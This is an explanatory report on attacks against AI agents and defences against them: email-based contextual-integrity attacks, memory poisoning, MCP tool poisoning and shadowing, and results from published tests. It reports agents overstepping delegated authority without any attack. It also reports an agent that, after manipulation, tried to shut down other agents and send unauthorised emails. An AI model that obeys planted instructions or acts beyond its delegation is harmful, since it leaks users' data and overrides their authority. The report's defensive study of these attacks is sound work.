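Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian propose asking whether an action is appropriate in its setting. They draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004, which judges the sharing of information by the norms of the setting and not by secrecy alone. A patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. The theory describes such a norm with five parameters, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend from sharing information to an agent's actions.

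| Parameter | Question about the agent's action | The salary email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request? | The employee |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The department heads |
| Subject | Whose data or interests does it affect? | The staff whose pay it covers |
| Information type | What data or action does the request involve? | A pay comparison, sent by email |
| Transmission principle | On what authority may the agent act? | The employee's request and the company's rules on pay data |

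An attacker can supply a false value for any of these. A forged message from the employee falsifies the sender, and an invented policy falsifies the transmission principle. Even with the facts, the agent must judge whether the action is legitimate, and an attacker can try to manipulate that judgment too. For example, an email might warn that an important client will leave unless someone confirms a meeting today. If the warning is true, confirming probably serves the user.

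To test the first kind of attack, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one model write emails to an assistant whose user had not authorised any replies. After each attempt, a judging model reported which parameter the assistant had misread. They sampled 150 scenarios and allowed three runs of up to 15 attempts for each. The attack eventually succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model against which the unrevised emails had almost never worked. The first email alone worked 61.4% of the time. The most common successful approach was to forge a message from the user, which the assistant accepted as a real instruction. A harness can address this mistake because it can distinguish messages that came through the user's own channel from text that only appears inside someone else's email.

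Attacks on the agent's judgement of legitimacy rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded in 79.0% of cases on GPT-5.2. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat the GPT-5.2 result as illustrative because the attacking model often broke the rule against inventing the user's consent.

Agents also overstepped when nobody was attacking them. In 300 scenarios, a user delegated some tasks to the agent without saying what the delegation excluded, and a later message asked for something outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the unauthorised request 29.9% of the time with no history of normal requests, and 7.0% of the time after up to ten ordinary requests had shown what the delegation covered. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. The history helps only if it is trustworthy, since an attacker who can influence the early exchanges could use them to set up a later request.

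In another 100 scenarios, a colleague's message asked for both an authorised internal task and an unauthorised email to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the outside email in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside communication needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two models. The employee in the office example could likewise add a sentence saying that the summary is only for the department heads, although a limit that matters should also be enforced in code.

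### Must an agent always fall for some attacks?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. Suppose an email says that the head of finance has approved a payment. In one case the approval is real, and in another an attacker has written an identical email. If the agent can't check the claim, it has the same information in both cases and must pay with the same probability, *p*. The chance that it wrongly pays the attacker is *p*, and the chance that it wrongly refuses the genuine request is 1 − *p*:

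chance of paying the attacker + chance of refusing the genuine request = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

At least one of these error rates must be 50% or more. Training can change *p*, but it cannot reduce the sum.

The proof depends on the two cases looking identical to the agent, and a check outside the email can make them look different. Suppose the agent can look up the payment in an approval system that the email's author cannot write to. It finds a record in the genuine case and none in the other, so it can avoid both errors. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge in an appendix that the theorem doesn't prove such identical pairs exist in every deployment. The "always" in their title needs that qualification.

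However, the check has to establish the right fact. A digital signature can show which account sent an email, but not that the head of finance approved this amount for this payee. An attacker may also have taken over the account. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian add that people can make an unlimited variety of claims, while each verification method covers only some of them.

How much trouble this causes depends on the agent's job. The office assistant needs to know which addresses belong to the department heads, and it can look them up in the company directory without relying on the pay survey. An agent that handles refund requests from the public will meet many claims that no database can confirm. One kind of error may also do much more harm than the other. If the assistant refuses a genuine request to add a recipient, the employee loses a few minutes, but if it accepts a false one, salary data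 leaves the company. In that case it makes sense to set *p* to zero and have the assistant ask.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. In its essay, David C bases the case on current models' lack of separate channels for instructions and data. A new kind of model might weaken that argument, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's would still hold, because a careful human clerk with the same email and no way to check it would face the same choice.

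David C warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. David C also repeats a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an agent that has read a stranger's email can do only what the stranger could do. This would block the forged payment approval, but it would also block a genuine one from a supplier unless someone confirmed it through another channel. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams aimed at people and said it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

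### Poisoned collections and memories

Many agents search a collection of documents before they answer. Typically, software converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of the question. Who wrote a passage does not affect its ranking. An attacker who can add documents to the collection can therefore write a passage designed to be retrieved when someone else later asks a particular question.

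PoisonedRAG, an early study of this attack, planted text designed both to match the target question and to shape the answer. The 70% success rate that Yang and colleagues cite comes from this study and required planted text in only 0.1% of the collection. AgentPoison hid material that stayed inactive until a later request contained a particular trigger, and reported a success rate above 80%. Dash and colleagues object that AgentPoison assumes direct access to the agent's memory, which an outsider would rarely have. A later attack, MINJA, inserted false records using only ordinary queries and achieved an average success rate of 76.8%.

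Research in 2026 has concentrated on an attacker who has no access to the memory or the user's chat and can only leave text where the agent will read it. Dash and colleagues describe four ways in which such text can enter long-term memory:

- The agent obeys an explicit request in the text to remember something.
- The agent has a standing instruction to save useful information, and the text appears to qualify.
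- The harness shortens a long conversation, and the summary that it saves includes the hostile text.
- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, including a step that the attacker suggested.

The last route can reinforce itself, because an agent that revises its procedures may treat each error-free run as confirmation that every step is sound.

Dash and colleagues compared two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, using the same model. The attacker's instruction entered memory in 34% of tests on OpenClaw and 67% on HERMES. Once there, it influenced a related task in a new session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES. HERMES saves information more freely and puts its memory into every new session, which helps it remember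 but also made it easier to poison. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. In many of the tests, the agent received the hostile text directly in a labelled block, so the rates may differ in a real deployment.

Pulipaka and colleagues found that a planted memory is most dangerous when a later task relates to it. Their retrieval system returned the memory for 94% to 98% of related agent tasks and 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. When retrieved for a related task, the memory led to the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. The full attack, from the document to the later action, had a success rate of 3% to 66% on related tasks. Much of that range comes from the first step, saving the memory, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved memories meant to trigger actions.

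The effect of an injection on later tasks also depends on the design of the memory system. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems by adding one hostile passage to a tool result and letting the agent continue with ordinary tasks. The agent pursued the attacker's goal in about 8% of later tasks with Graphiti and Mem0, and in 21% with A-MEM. Graphiti had stored some form of the passage in 98% of runs, but it retrieves short facts about how things relate to one another, and these often left the passage out.

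A large store of harmless memories weakens the attack but does not stop it. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations before the attack. With Memora, the most susceptible system in that test, the attack affected only 5% of later tasks but succeeded at least once in 45% of runs. A security team that checked one later task per run would probably miss most of the runs in which the attack succeeded.

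### Text that spreads

Deleting the original entry may not clean a poisoned memory. An agent that acts on a false memory may save a record of what it did, which creates a second copy in its own words. In the *MemoryDojo* tests of the A-MEM memory system, about 40% of the retrievals that contained hostile text included entries the agent had created or rewritten in later sessions. Optimising the attack for A-MEM raised the share to 63%. Several entries that agree with each other can also make a false instruction look like established practice.

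Copies can also build up across agents, as in the viral agent loop that Morris II demonstrated. The department heads' assistants might save a hostile line from the salary summary and repeat it in a reply weeks later. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) names the general problem, in which outside content gains authority when an agent rewrites it as something the user said or did.

A memory can also become dangerous without changing if it links to a document that someone else can edit. Maiti recounts a case from a two-week study of live agents, in which an outsider persuaded an agent to co-write a set of rules. The agent saved a link to the rules in its memory, and the outsider could still edit them. The outsider later added instructions disguised as holidays, and the agent tried to shut down other agents, remove people from a chat server and send unauthorised emails. A check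 on what the agent wrote to memory would have found only the link. An agent that needs such a document should save a reviewed copy or treat the page as untrusted each time it opens the link.

### Controls on memory writes

The simplest control is to save less. Dash and colleagues recommend a precise list of what an agent may store, instead of a general instruction to remember anything useful. The office assistant might save the employee's preferred report format, but never addresses or permissions that it found in a document.

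The harness should record the source of anything it saves. The model should not write this label, since hostile text could influence what it writes. In the design from *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, the platform keeps the record and uses it, rather than the wording of the memory, to decide what the memory may authorise. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) argues for this approach over scanning because a planted memory can look harmless until it takes effect, so a scanner may find nothing when the agent saves it.

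The label also has to follow the information when the agent rewrites it. *MemLineage* (Ouyang, 2026) attaches a signed record of origin to each memory and a record of which earlier memories influenced it. The system checks this history before allowing a sensitive action.

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested whether showing such labels to the model is enough. Six models worked through 60 sessions as a simulated back-office assistant that paid invoices and sent reports, and each encountered 150 planted items. In the first condition, memories had no labels. In the second, the model could see whether each memory was trusted. In the third, the harness also enforced the labels, so an untrusted memory could not start a payment or send data unless the user confirmed it. The table gives the share of planted items that later caused a wrong action.

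| Model | No labels | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Labels alone were nearly sufficient for four models but clearly insufficient for the other two. They may have worked on the four because vendors train those models to rank sources, though Motwani did not test this. Even if an organisation's current model respects labels, its next one may not, which is a good reason to enforce them in the harness. The remaining 5% on Llama came from confirmations, because the simulated user approved one in ten bad requests. The figure rose to 15% with a user who approved half of them.

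Enforcement interrupts users even when nobody is attacking. Suppliers sometimes change their bank accounts, and they usually announce it by email. In Motwani's test without planted items, each legitimate fact from outside required one exchange with the user the first time an action depended on it. The share of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user fell to 86% for every model, from between 89% and 100%. The 86% figure reflects the mix of tasks, and an agent that relies on more facts from outsiders would ask more often. Real users may not know the answer or may copy it from the same hostile email.

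Poor design can make this drawback worse. In the condition with labels but no enforcement, the harness merged memories about the same topic and gave the result the lowest level of trust, so a user's own statement could become untrusted after being merged with a note from an email. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed only 75% of requests without asking the user a question, and 55 of its 130 questions were about details the user had already supplied. Keeping trusted and untrusted memories apart removed the problem.

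Filters that read memories can withhold harmless ones. Bhowmik tested four defences on harmless conversations and found no measurable loss of average accuracy, with a margin of error of 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points. But the filter that judged memories without context withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, while adding only 3% to the number of tokens processed. This could matter a great deal if the missing memory were the user's instruction never to email salary data outside the company.

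Memory expiry limits how long a planted memory can persist, but it also deletes useful facts. Motwani's harness discarded untrusted memories after 20 sessions unless the user confirmed them, and some legitimate details were gone by the time an agent needed them.

Labels that record where a saved item came from are most useful once someone discovers a hostile document. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that contained a planted item. Without labels, 67% to 93% of the saved items stayed in memory, because the agent's notes did not record their sources. With labels, none remained. But the harness assigned sources by session, so withdrawing a hostile document would also delete any true fact the agent noted in the same session. Motwani did not measure how much legitimate memory this removed. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) also recommends write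 logs and saved versions of the memory, which would let a company restore facts deleted by mistake.

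## Approving tools and checking their descriptions

The defences for documents and memories work poorly for tool descriptions. A harness can mark the pay survey as data and tell the model to ignore any instructions in it, but the model has to follow some of the instructions in a tool description to use the tool correctly. The company therefore has to check each description before the model reads it and again whenever a supplier changes it, though most agent software does neither check.

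### Why the model follows a description

The model usually reads tool descriptions before the user's request and close to the developer's instructions. It can't check them against a tool's code because it never sees the code, as Ye, Zhang and colleagues point out in *TRUSTDESC* (2026). Honest descriptions also contain plenty of instructions. For example, one spreadsheet tool in their study rejects any formula that lacks a leading equals sign, so a good description has to tell the model to include it.

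A hostile supplier can write in the same style. If the outside firm's description of `fetch_url` contained a rule about how to address emails, the assistant might follow that rule when emailing the salary summary, without calling `fetch_url`. The log would contain a call to the IT department's own mail tool, so a company that monitored only calls to `fetch_url` would miss it.

### Tool poisoning and its variants

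The term "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, published by the security company Invariant Labs on April 1, 2025. The company's researchers connected Cursor, a coding agent, to a server with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. Instructions in the tool's description led the agent to read the user's private login keys and a configuration file, then pass them to the server in an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog hid most of the argument, including the keys.

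In a second experiment, the researchers added a trusted server for sending email. The addition tool's description made the agent send every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. The agent never mentioned the change, and the wrong address appeared only in the tool call's arguments.

| Variant | What the attacker does | Check that addresses it |
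|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | Puts instructions to the model in a tool's metadata | A reviewer reads all the metadata |
| Shadowing | Writes one tool's description so that it changes how the model uses another tool | The reviewer looks for any mention of other tools |
| Rug pull | Changes a tool after someone has approved it | The host compares the tool with a stored record |
| Look-alike name | Gives a hostile tool the same name as a trusted one, or nearly the same | The host rejects duplicates and the reviewer checks the supplier |
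| Promotional description | Praises a tool so that the model prefers it to its rivals | The reviewer removes the praise |
| Invented package name | Registers a package name that models tend to make up | The harness installs packages only from an approved list |

An attacker can combine these techniques. A supplier could offer a harmless tool until the company approves it, then change its description to shadow `send_email`. The log would still list only calls to trusted tools.

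Researchers use different terms for these attacks. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) uses "tool poisoning" for a hostile tool that impersonates a trusted one, which the table lists under look-alike names. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) calls the use of promotional descriptions a "preference manipulation attack". Ye and colleagues found an example of such a description among real servers. Users asked their agent to look up programming documentation with a tool called Context7, but the agent could pick a rival whose description contained strong praise and rules about when to use it. The supplier may have meant this as advertising, but a reviewer can reject such wording without deciding whether anyone meant harm.

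### MCPTox

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of tool poisoning. The researchers took 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, added a poisoned tool to each server's list, and gave the model an ordinary request. Every attack was designed to make the model misuse one of the server's legitimate tools, either by calling it for the attacker's purpose or by altering its arguments. The researchers counted an attack as a failure if the model called the poisoned tool.

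The average attack success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet openly refused more often than any other model, but in under 3% of cases. When Wang and colleagues moved attacks from earlier tests of hostile tool results into tool descriptions, almost none worked. A model's score on hostile tool results is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle hostile descriptions.

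They concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. That may have been true of the models available in 2025, but in results from 2026 the relationship between capability and vulnerability differs by vendor.

MCPTox scored the tool calls a model requested but did not measure their effects. It also could not show whether the software around the model offered any protection.

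### A test that executed the calls

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (November 2026), Shaikh and Montaruli addressed both gaps by executing the calls and running the same models through different frameworks, the libraries that developers use to build a harness. The study covered all 9,720 combinations of 45 attack scenarios, 18 models and 12 set-ups. Eleven set-ups used frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI. The twelfth, the baseline, used OpenAI's programming interface without a framework.

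In each cell, the agent had access to two servers. An honest one offered five tools for handling files and making web requests, and a malicious one supplied the hostile text. The workspace contained a fake secret. The user's request was harmless, and two independent checks looked for damage:

- The first searched the transcript and the malicious server's log for tool calls that the agent had actually sent, looking for the attacker's address, the secret or an attempt to read the planted file.
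- The second used a separate web server that stood in for the attacker's and logged any request that arrived during the test.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if either check found evidence that it had worked. They got no verdict in 505 cells, because of errors or because the framework didn't support the model. In the other 9,215 cells, attacks succeeded 2,113 times (22.9%), though the strength of the evidence varied.

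| Strongest evidence | Successful attacks | Share of successes | Share of all scored cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's web server received the secret | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| It received a request without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The agent sent a suspicious tool call, but no request reached that server | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |

In 1,067 of the cases in the last row, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call and returned a dummy answer without making a web request. A real attacker would run that server and receive whatever the arguments contained. In another 290 cases, the agent read the planted file but sent nothing. The 22.9% is therefore the rate at which agents took a harmful step that the attacker wanted. Theft of the secret was confirmed in 2.8% of cells.

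The verdicts seem reliable. The researchers checked 1,259 transcripts by hand, and the overall attack success rate differed by 0.1 percentage points in a second full run. The rate would fall to 22.4% if every error counted as a resisted attack and rise to 24.9% if every error counted as a success.

### Differences between models

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of framework.

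| Model | Successful attacks ÷ scored cells | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 ÷ 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 ÷ 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 ÷ 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 ÷ 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 ÷ 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 ÷ 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 ÷ 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 ÷ 533 | 43.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 235 ÷ 533 | 44.1% |
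| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 ÷ 493 | 49.7% |

Neither a model's size nor its release date reliably predicts how well it will do. Newer Claude models did much better than older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did twice as badly as its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli think vendors' investment in safety training most likely explains the differences, though they did not test this.

Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. In 4 of Claude Sonnet 5's 10 failures, the model correctly described the text as a prompt injection but made the harmful call anyway. A harness that checked the model's output for such warnings would therefore also have to block the call.

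The DeepSeek-R1 result needs caution. The attack success rate against the model was over 60% in MCPTox and 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's study. The two studies used different attacks and definitions of success, which may account for the gap. Shaikh and Montaruli also did not measure how often each model completed ordinary tasks without an attack, so a model that rarely managed to use its tools would look resistant in their test.

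The scenarios also came from published techniques, so some models may have seen similar attacks in training and could do worse against new ones. The test concentrated on data theft in single-turn conversations and would not have detected a tool that corrupted a payroll file. Eight of the model names do not refer to a fixed version, so any of them may already refer to a different model.

### What the frameworks contributed

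The success rate was between 23.4% and 26.1% in nine of the twelve set-ups. These nine included the baseline without a framework, at 25.3%, so for most developers a framework added almost nothing to the model's own resistance. However, these rates are averages, and for Llama 4 Maverick the best and worst of the nine differed by 36.5 percentage points.

Shaikh and Montaruli read the source code to find out why the rates were so similar. All eleven frameworks copy descriptions into the model's context without checking them for instructions, web addresses or unusual length. None compares a description with the one the server sent last time.

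Two frameworks had lower rates, though their developers had not set out to stop tool poisoning. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6%. It refuses to start if two servers offer tools with the same name. Fourteen of the 45 scenarios reused a trusted tool's name, so this rule blocked 250 cells before the model read anything. Without those cells, Pydantic AI's rate is 123 out of 492, or 25.0%, about the same as the others.

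AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, because the part that executes tool calls rarely completed the outgoing request. The model still generated the harmful call, so a developer who connected the tools differently might lose the protection. The study didn't measure ordinary performance, so it doesn't show whether AG2 also fails to complete legitimate requests.

At the other end of the range, the rate in smolagents was 34.4%. This framework presents tools to the model as Python code, and the researchers suspect that safety training on the usual format does not transfer well to code.

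The test may understate what some frameworks do about duplicate tool names. In five of them, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, a name clash would normally cause an error or remove one of the two tools. The researchers' code merged the tool lists first and kept the malicious version, which let them test the model in every scenario but removed any accidental protection the clashes might have given.

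### Who is supposed to check?

Shaikh and Montaruli reported the problems to four organisations in five disclosures. All five were rejected, for three kinds of reason.

In reply to a report about rug pulls, the maintainers of the MCP development kit said the defence is for the host to review tool calls, "not a notification the attacker controls". They are right that a malicious server won't announce its changes honestly, but the Cursor experiment showed that reviewing calls can achieve little when the dialog hides the arguments. The host can also detect a changed description without notice from the server.

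LangChain received two reports. In response to one, it said that its library passes on information exactly as MCP supplies it and "is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". The other was about a function that did not check tool arguments against their schema, which LangChain said was intended.

Microsoft (for its AutoGen framework) and deepset (which makes Haystack) both responded that users are supposed to connect only servers they trust. Microsoft added that an attacker would already have to control a server. deepset said customers have to vet MCP servers like any other outside service, but agreed to make this clearer in its documentation.

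That comparison is incomplete because a supplier whose text enters the model's context can influence every other tool in the session. If the company uses an ordinary web service for pay data, the supplier can return false figures but can't change where the company's email goes. Shaikh and Montaruli reply that each vendor leaves the job to another, so the only working defence is the model's training, which no provider guarantees by contract and any update could change.

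The current MCP specification recommends that applications show which tools the model can use and show the user a call's inputs before sending it. It does not require anyone to sign tool descriptions, store hashes of them, screen them or show them in full. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 revision tightened the rules on logins and reworked how clients store tool lists, but nothing in it protects the integrity of descriptions.

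The revision did forbid servers from varying their tool lists between connections. A server that follows this rule is easier to review, but a malicious server can ignore it. Lists may still vary with the user's permissions, so a reviewer should log in with the account the agent will use.

Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the revision moves enforcement from the protocol to the companies that deploy it. Those companies were already responsible for checking tool descriptions. According to the previous version of the specification, MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The company with the office assistant therefore needs its own approval procedure.

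### Checking the source and signature

The reviewer's first job is to find out who supplies the server and to get its address or package directly from that supplier. The name a server reports doesn't identify the supplier, because two servers can report the same name. A listing in a public registry is weak evidence unless the registry's operators verify suppliers. For a server that runs on the company's own machines, the IT department can install a fixed version of the package and verify its signature, as it would for other software. The signature covers the code and any descriptions stored in the package, but a remote server can send any description.

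ETDI, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, would extend signatures to the tool definitions. Bhatt and colleagues propose that each supplier sign a tool's name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions with a private key. The client then checks the definition in three steps:

1. It verifies the signature with the supplier's public key and rejects the tool if the signature is invalid.
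2. It looks up the version that the user approved before. If the version number is new, or the number is the same but the content has changed, it asks for approval again.
3. It stores the approved version, permissions and a hash of the content for the next comparison.

A second form of ETDI uses OAuth, the standard behind most "sign in with" buttons. An identity provider that the company already trusts verifies the supplier's identity, and the tool's definition lists its permissions as OAuth scopes, such as permission to read a calendar. Administrators can then manage trust in one place instead of distributing keys to every client.

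A valid signature prevents anyone from passing off a tool as someone else's. It doesn't show that the description is honest, since the outside firm could sign a hostile description of `fetch_url` with its own key. Suppliers also have to adopt the scheme. Without their help, a company that uses unsigned tools can still do the comparison in the last two steps, but it can't do the first step.

### Reading the full text

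The reviewer should see exactly what the model will see, including the tool's name, title and description, the description of each argument, and the annotations. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, attacks through annotations succeeded in 24.3% of cells and direct tool poisoning in 27.2%, so a reviewer who reads only the main description will miss some working attacks. The review tool should also reveal invisible characters, although attacks that relied on them failed in all 209 cells.

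The Cursor experiments suggest some warning signs. A description of `fetch_url` shouldn't need to mention `send_email`, or files and credentials that aren't needed to fetch a page. A free-text argument with no obvious purpose can carry stolen data. Any request to keep something from the user is enough reason to reject the tool. Some legitimate descriptions mention other tools from the same server, for example to explain which one to use for a large file, so the reviewer has to judge whether the mention makes sense.

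Some hosts act on a tool's annotations. The four main ones state whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a server omits them, the host should assume the riskier answer to each. But a server can label a tool read-only and then delete the user's files. When the annotations were being designed, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use information that it can't trust, and the maintainers settled on calling the annotations hints.

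The label "read-only" could be accurate for `fetch_url` and still mislead. The tool changes nothing on the company's systems, but the web address it requests can carry salary data to a stranger. A host that skipped confirmation for every read-only tool would allow this. The reviewer should record the company's own answer to each question, and the host should use that answer instead of the supplier's.

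### What a scanner adds

A company with hundreds of tools will want software to screen their descriptions first. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that flags a description if it matches common patterns of instruction, contains encoded text or runs to more than 500 characters. The scanner rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios, or 44.4%. It also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers, or 7.2%.

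All the detections came from the instruction patterns. The check for encoded text found none of the attacks, and the length check found nothing new. The checks missed the other 25 scenarios because the hostile text was outside the description or because its wording didn't match the patterns. Some attacks, for instance, read like company policy or used another language. Six of the nine false alarms were descriptions that sensibly referred to a related tool.

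Suppose the company scans 1,000 tools, of which 10 are poisoned:

poisoned tools caught = 10 × 20/45 ≈ 4.4

false alarms = 990 × 9/125 ≈ 71.3

The scanner would raise about 76 alarms, and only about one in 17 would point to a poisoned tool. About six poisoned tools would pass, so 0.6% of the tools that passed would be poisoned, compared with 1% before the scan.

This example assumes that the 45 scenarios resemble the attacks the company will face, and that the ten public servers resemble its honest suppliers. It also treats each scenario as one tool. A scenario counted as rejected if the scanner flagged any of its descriptions, and the 45 scenarios had 95 descriptions in total, so the rejection rate per poisoned description could be lower. An attacker who could test against the scanner would get more poisoned descriptions past it. The share of poisoned tools is invented, and as with the document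 filters, a lower share would mean a larger proportion of false alarms.

A scan like this is still worth running because it takes few resources. The company should use it to decide which descriptions a person reads first, and should not treat a pass as approval.

### Pinning descriptions and approving changes

After approving a tool, the host needs to detect changes to it. Invariant Labs recommends pinning, which means accepting only the approved version of a tool. To pin a description, the host stores its hash, a short string computed from the text that changes if even one character does, when the reviewer approves the tool. Each time the server sends its tool list, the host computes the hash again and compares it with the stored one before passing anything to the model.

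If the hashes differ, the host withholds the tool until someone approves the new text. Suppose the outside firm adds a sentence to the description of `fetch_url` overnight. The next morning, the assistant would have no web tool, and the reviewer would see the old and new descriptions with the added sentence highlighted. The employee might have to wait an hour for the salary report. The host should also withhold any new tool the firm adds to its server, because it has no stored hash.

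The hash should cover everything the model reads, including the schemas, and every annotation the host acts on. The host should also keep hashes between sessions. In all twelve set-ups that Shaikh and Montaruli tested, the client requested the tool list at most once per session, so a host that discarded its hashes after each session would have none from an earlier session to compare.

Frequent harmless edits are the main practical problem, because a reviewer who sees thirty corrected typos a week may start approving changes without reading them. The company could accept updates on a fixed schedule and keep the old version in the meantime, if the server still supports it.

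Pinning a tool's description does not detect a change in what the tool does. Bhatt and colleagues describe a wallpaper tool that passes review and later starts uploading the user's financial documents without changing its name or version number. A hash of its description would still match. ETDI can also include a hash of the API contract, which formally specifies the requests a service accepts and the answers it returns. That second hash would expose a new kind of request but not new code behind an old one. For a local server, the IT department can pin the code as well. For a remote server such as the one behind `fetch_url`, the company has to rely on the supplier and on limits to what the tool can reach.

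### Handling duplicate names

A host can easily copy Pydantic AI's rule by refusing to load a server if one of its tools has the same name as a tool the company has already approved. MCP treats names as case-sensitive, so the comparison should ignore case. Otherwise a hostile `Send_Email` could be loaded alongside the real `send_email`. Names that differ by a letter or an underscore would still pass, so the reviewer needs to look for those.

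The specification recommends a less strict solution, such as adding a server identifier to the front of each tool name. Agno's *Namespaced MCP tools prevent collisions in multi-server environments* (2025) announced such an option for its framework. Prefixes let the company keep two legitimate tools both called `search` and make the log easier to read. But a hostile tool also remains available, and the model may choose it if its description is more appealing. Rejection is safer for the office assistant, which has only four tools. A company that needs many suppliers will probably have to use prefixes and choose them itself, since a hostile server could report a trusted server's name.

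### Writing descriptions from the code

A company can also replace the supplier's description of a tool with its own. A developer could write these descriptions by hand for a few tools. Ye and colleagues built TrustDesc to generate them automatically from a tool's source code, because they assume attackers tamper with descriptions more often than with code.

TrustDesc first finds the code that a tool can execute and removes the rest. In one case, leftover code for an unused feature led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to describe the feature as available. A language model then writes a description from the remaining code. Since a supplier could also hide messages in this code, TrustDesc deletes all comments, shortens long names and removes words of praise from them. Finally, an agent tests the description's claims, and TrustDesc drops any that prove false.

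The researchers tested it on 52 tools from 12 public servers. An agent completed 84.1% of 208 tasks with the original descriptions and 87.7% on average with the generated ones. Many of the original descriptions were poor, and seven tools had no description of their arguments. Generating each new description with Gemini 3 Flash took about 26 seconds and cost 1.3 cents.

A bad tool description can cause a security problem. One spreadsheet tool blocked certain unsafe formulas, but its original description didn't mention this. When the tool returned an error, the agent wrote the same formula using a different tool without that check. A generated description included the restriction, so the agent could refuse the task at the start.

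The evidence that TrustDesc resists attacks is weaker. Ye and colleagues applied it to seven published examples of poisoned tools and confirmed by reading the results that none of the hostile or promotional wording survived. They also had a model spend 15 rounds renaming functions and variables to make a tool more attractive. When an agent chose between the altered tool and the original, it picked the altered one 44.7% to 67.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The rate did not rise steadily over the rounds, which the researchers take as a sign of robustness. But an attacker would keep the most successful version. With only 12 tools, some of the variation may also be chance.

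TrustDesc assumes that the code is not malicious and that the company can read it. The researchers had to drop eight of the 20 servers they sampled at random because they were remote or required a paid account. The IT department could use TrustDesc on `read_file`, `send_email` and its own copy of `summarize`, but not on `fetch_url`, whose code runs on the outside firm's server. That is the tool whose supplier the department has most reason to check. Even if the firm shared its source code, the company couldn't confirm that the server was running it. The IT department could instead write a short description of `fetch_url` by hand and give that to the model. This would keep the firm's wording out of the context until the tool returned its first result.

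## Limiting permissions and where data may go

A tool with an accurate description can still do a lot of damage if its credentials allow too much, so the company needs to limit what each approved tool can do. It also needs to control where data goes, because a series of permitted calls can send the salary data outside the company.

### Least privilege for each tool

Microsoft's rule of thumb is that anything an agent can do for its user, it can also do because of a model's mistake or a prompt injection. The IT department can therefore replace the office assistant's broad drive login with one that can only read the salary spreadsheet. If the mail system supports it, the department could also restrict the mail login to sending to addresses inside the company.

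According to CyberScoop, guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommends that each agent have its own verified identity and use short-lived credentials. A separate identity lets administrators tell the assistant's actions from the employee's and cancel only the assistant's access. A ten-minute login may be enough for the salary report, and a thief who obtains it the next day can't use it. Neither measure stops an injection during the run, when the assistant's login is still valid.

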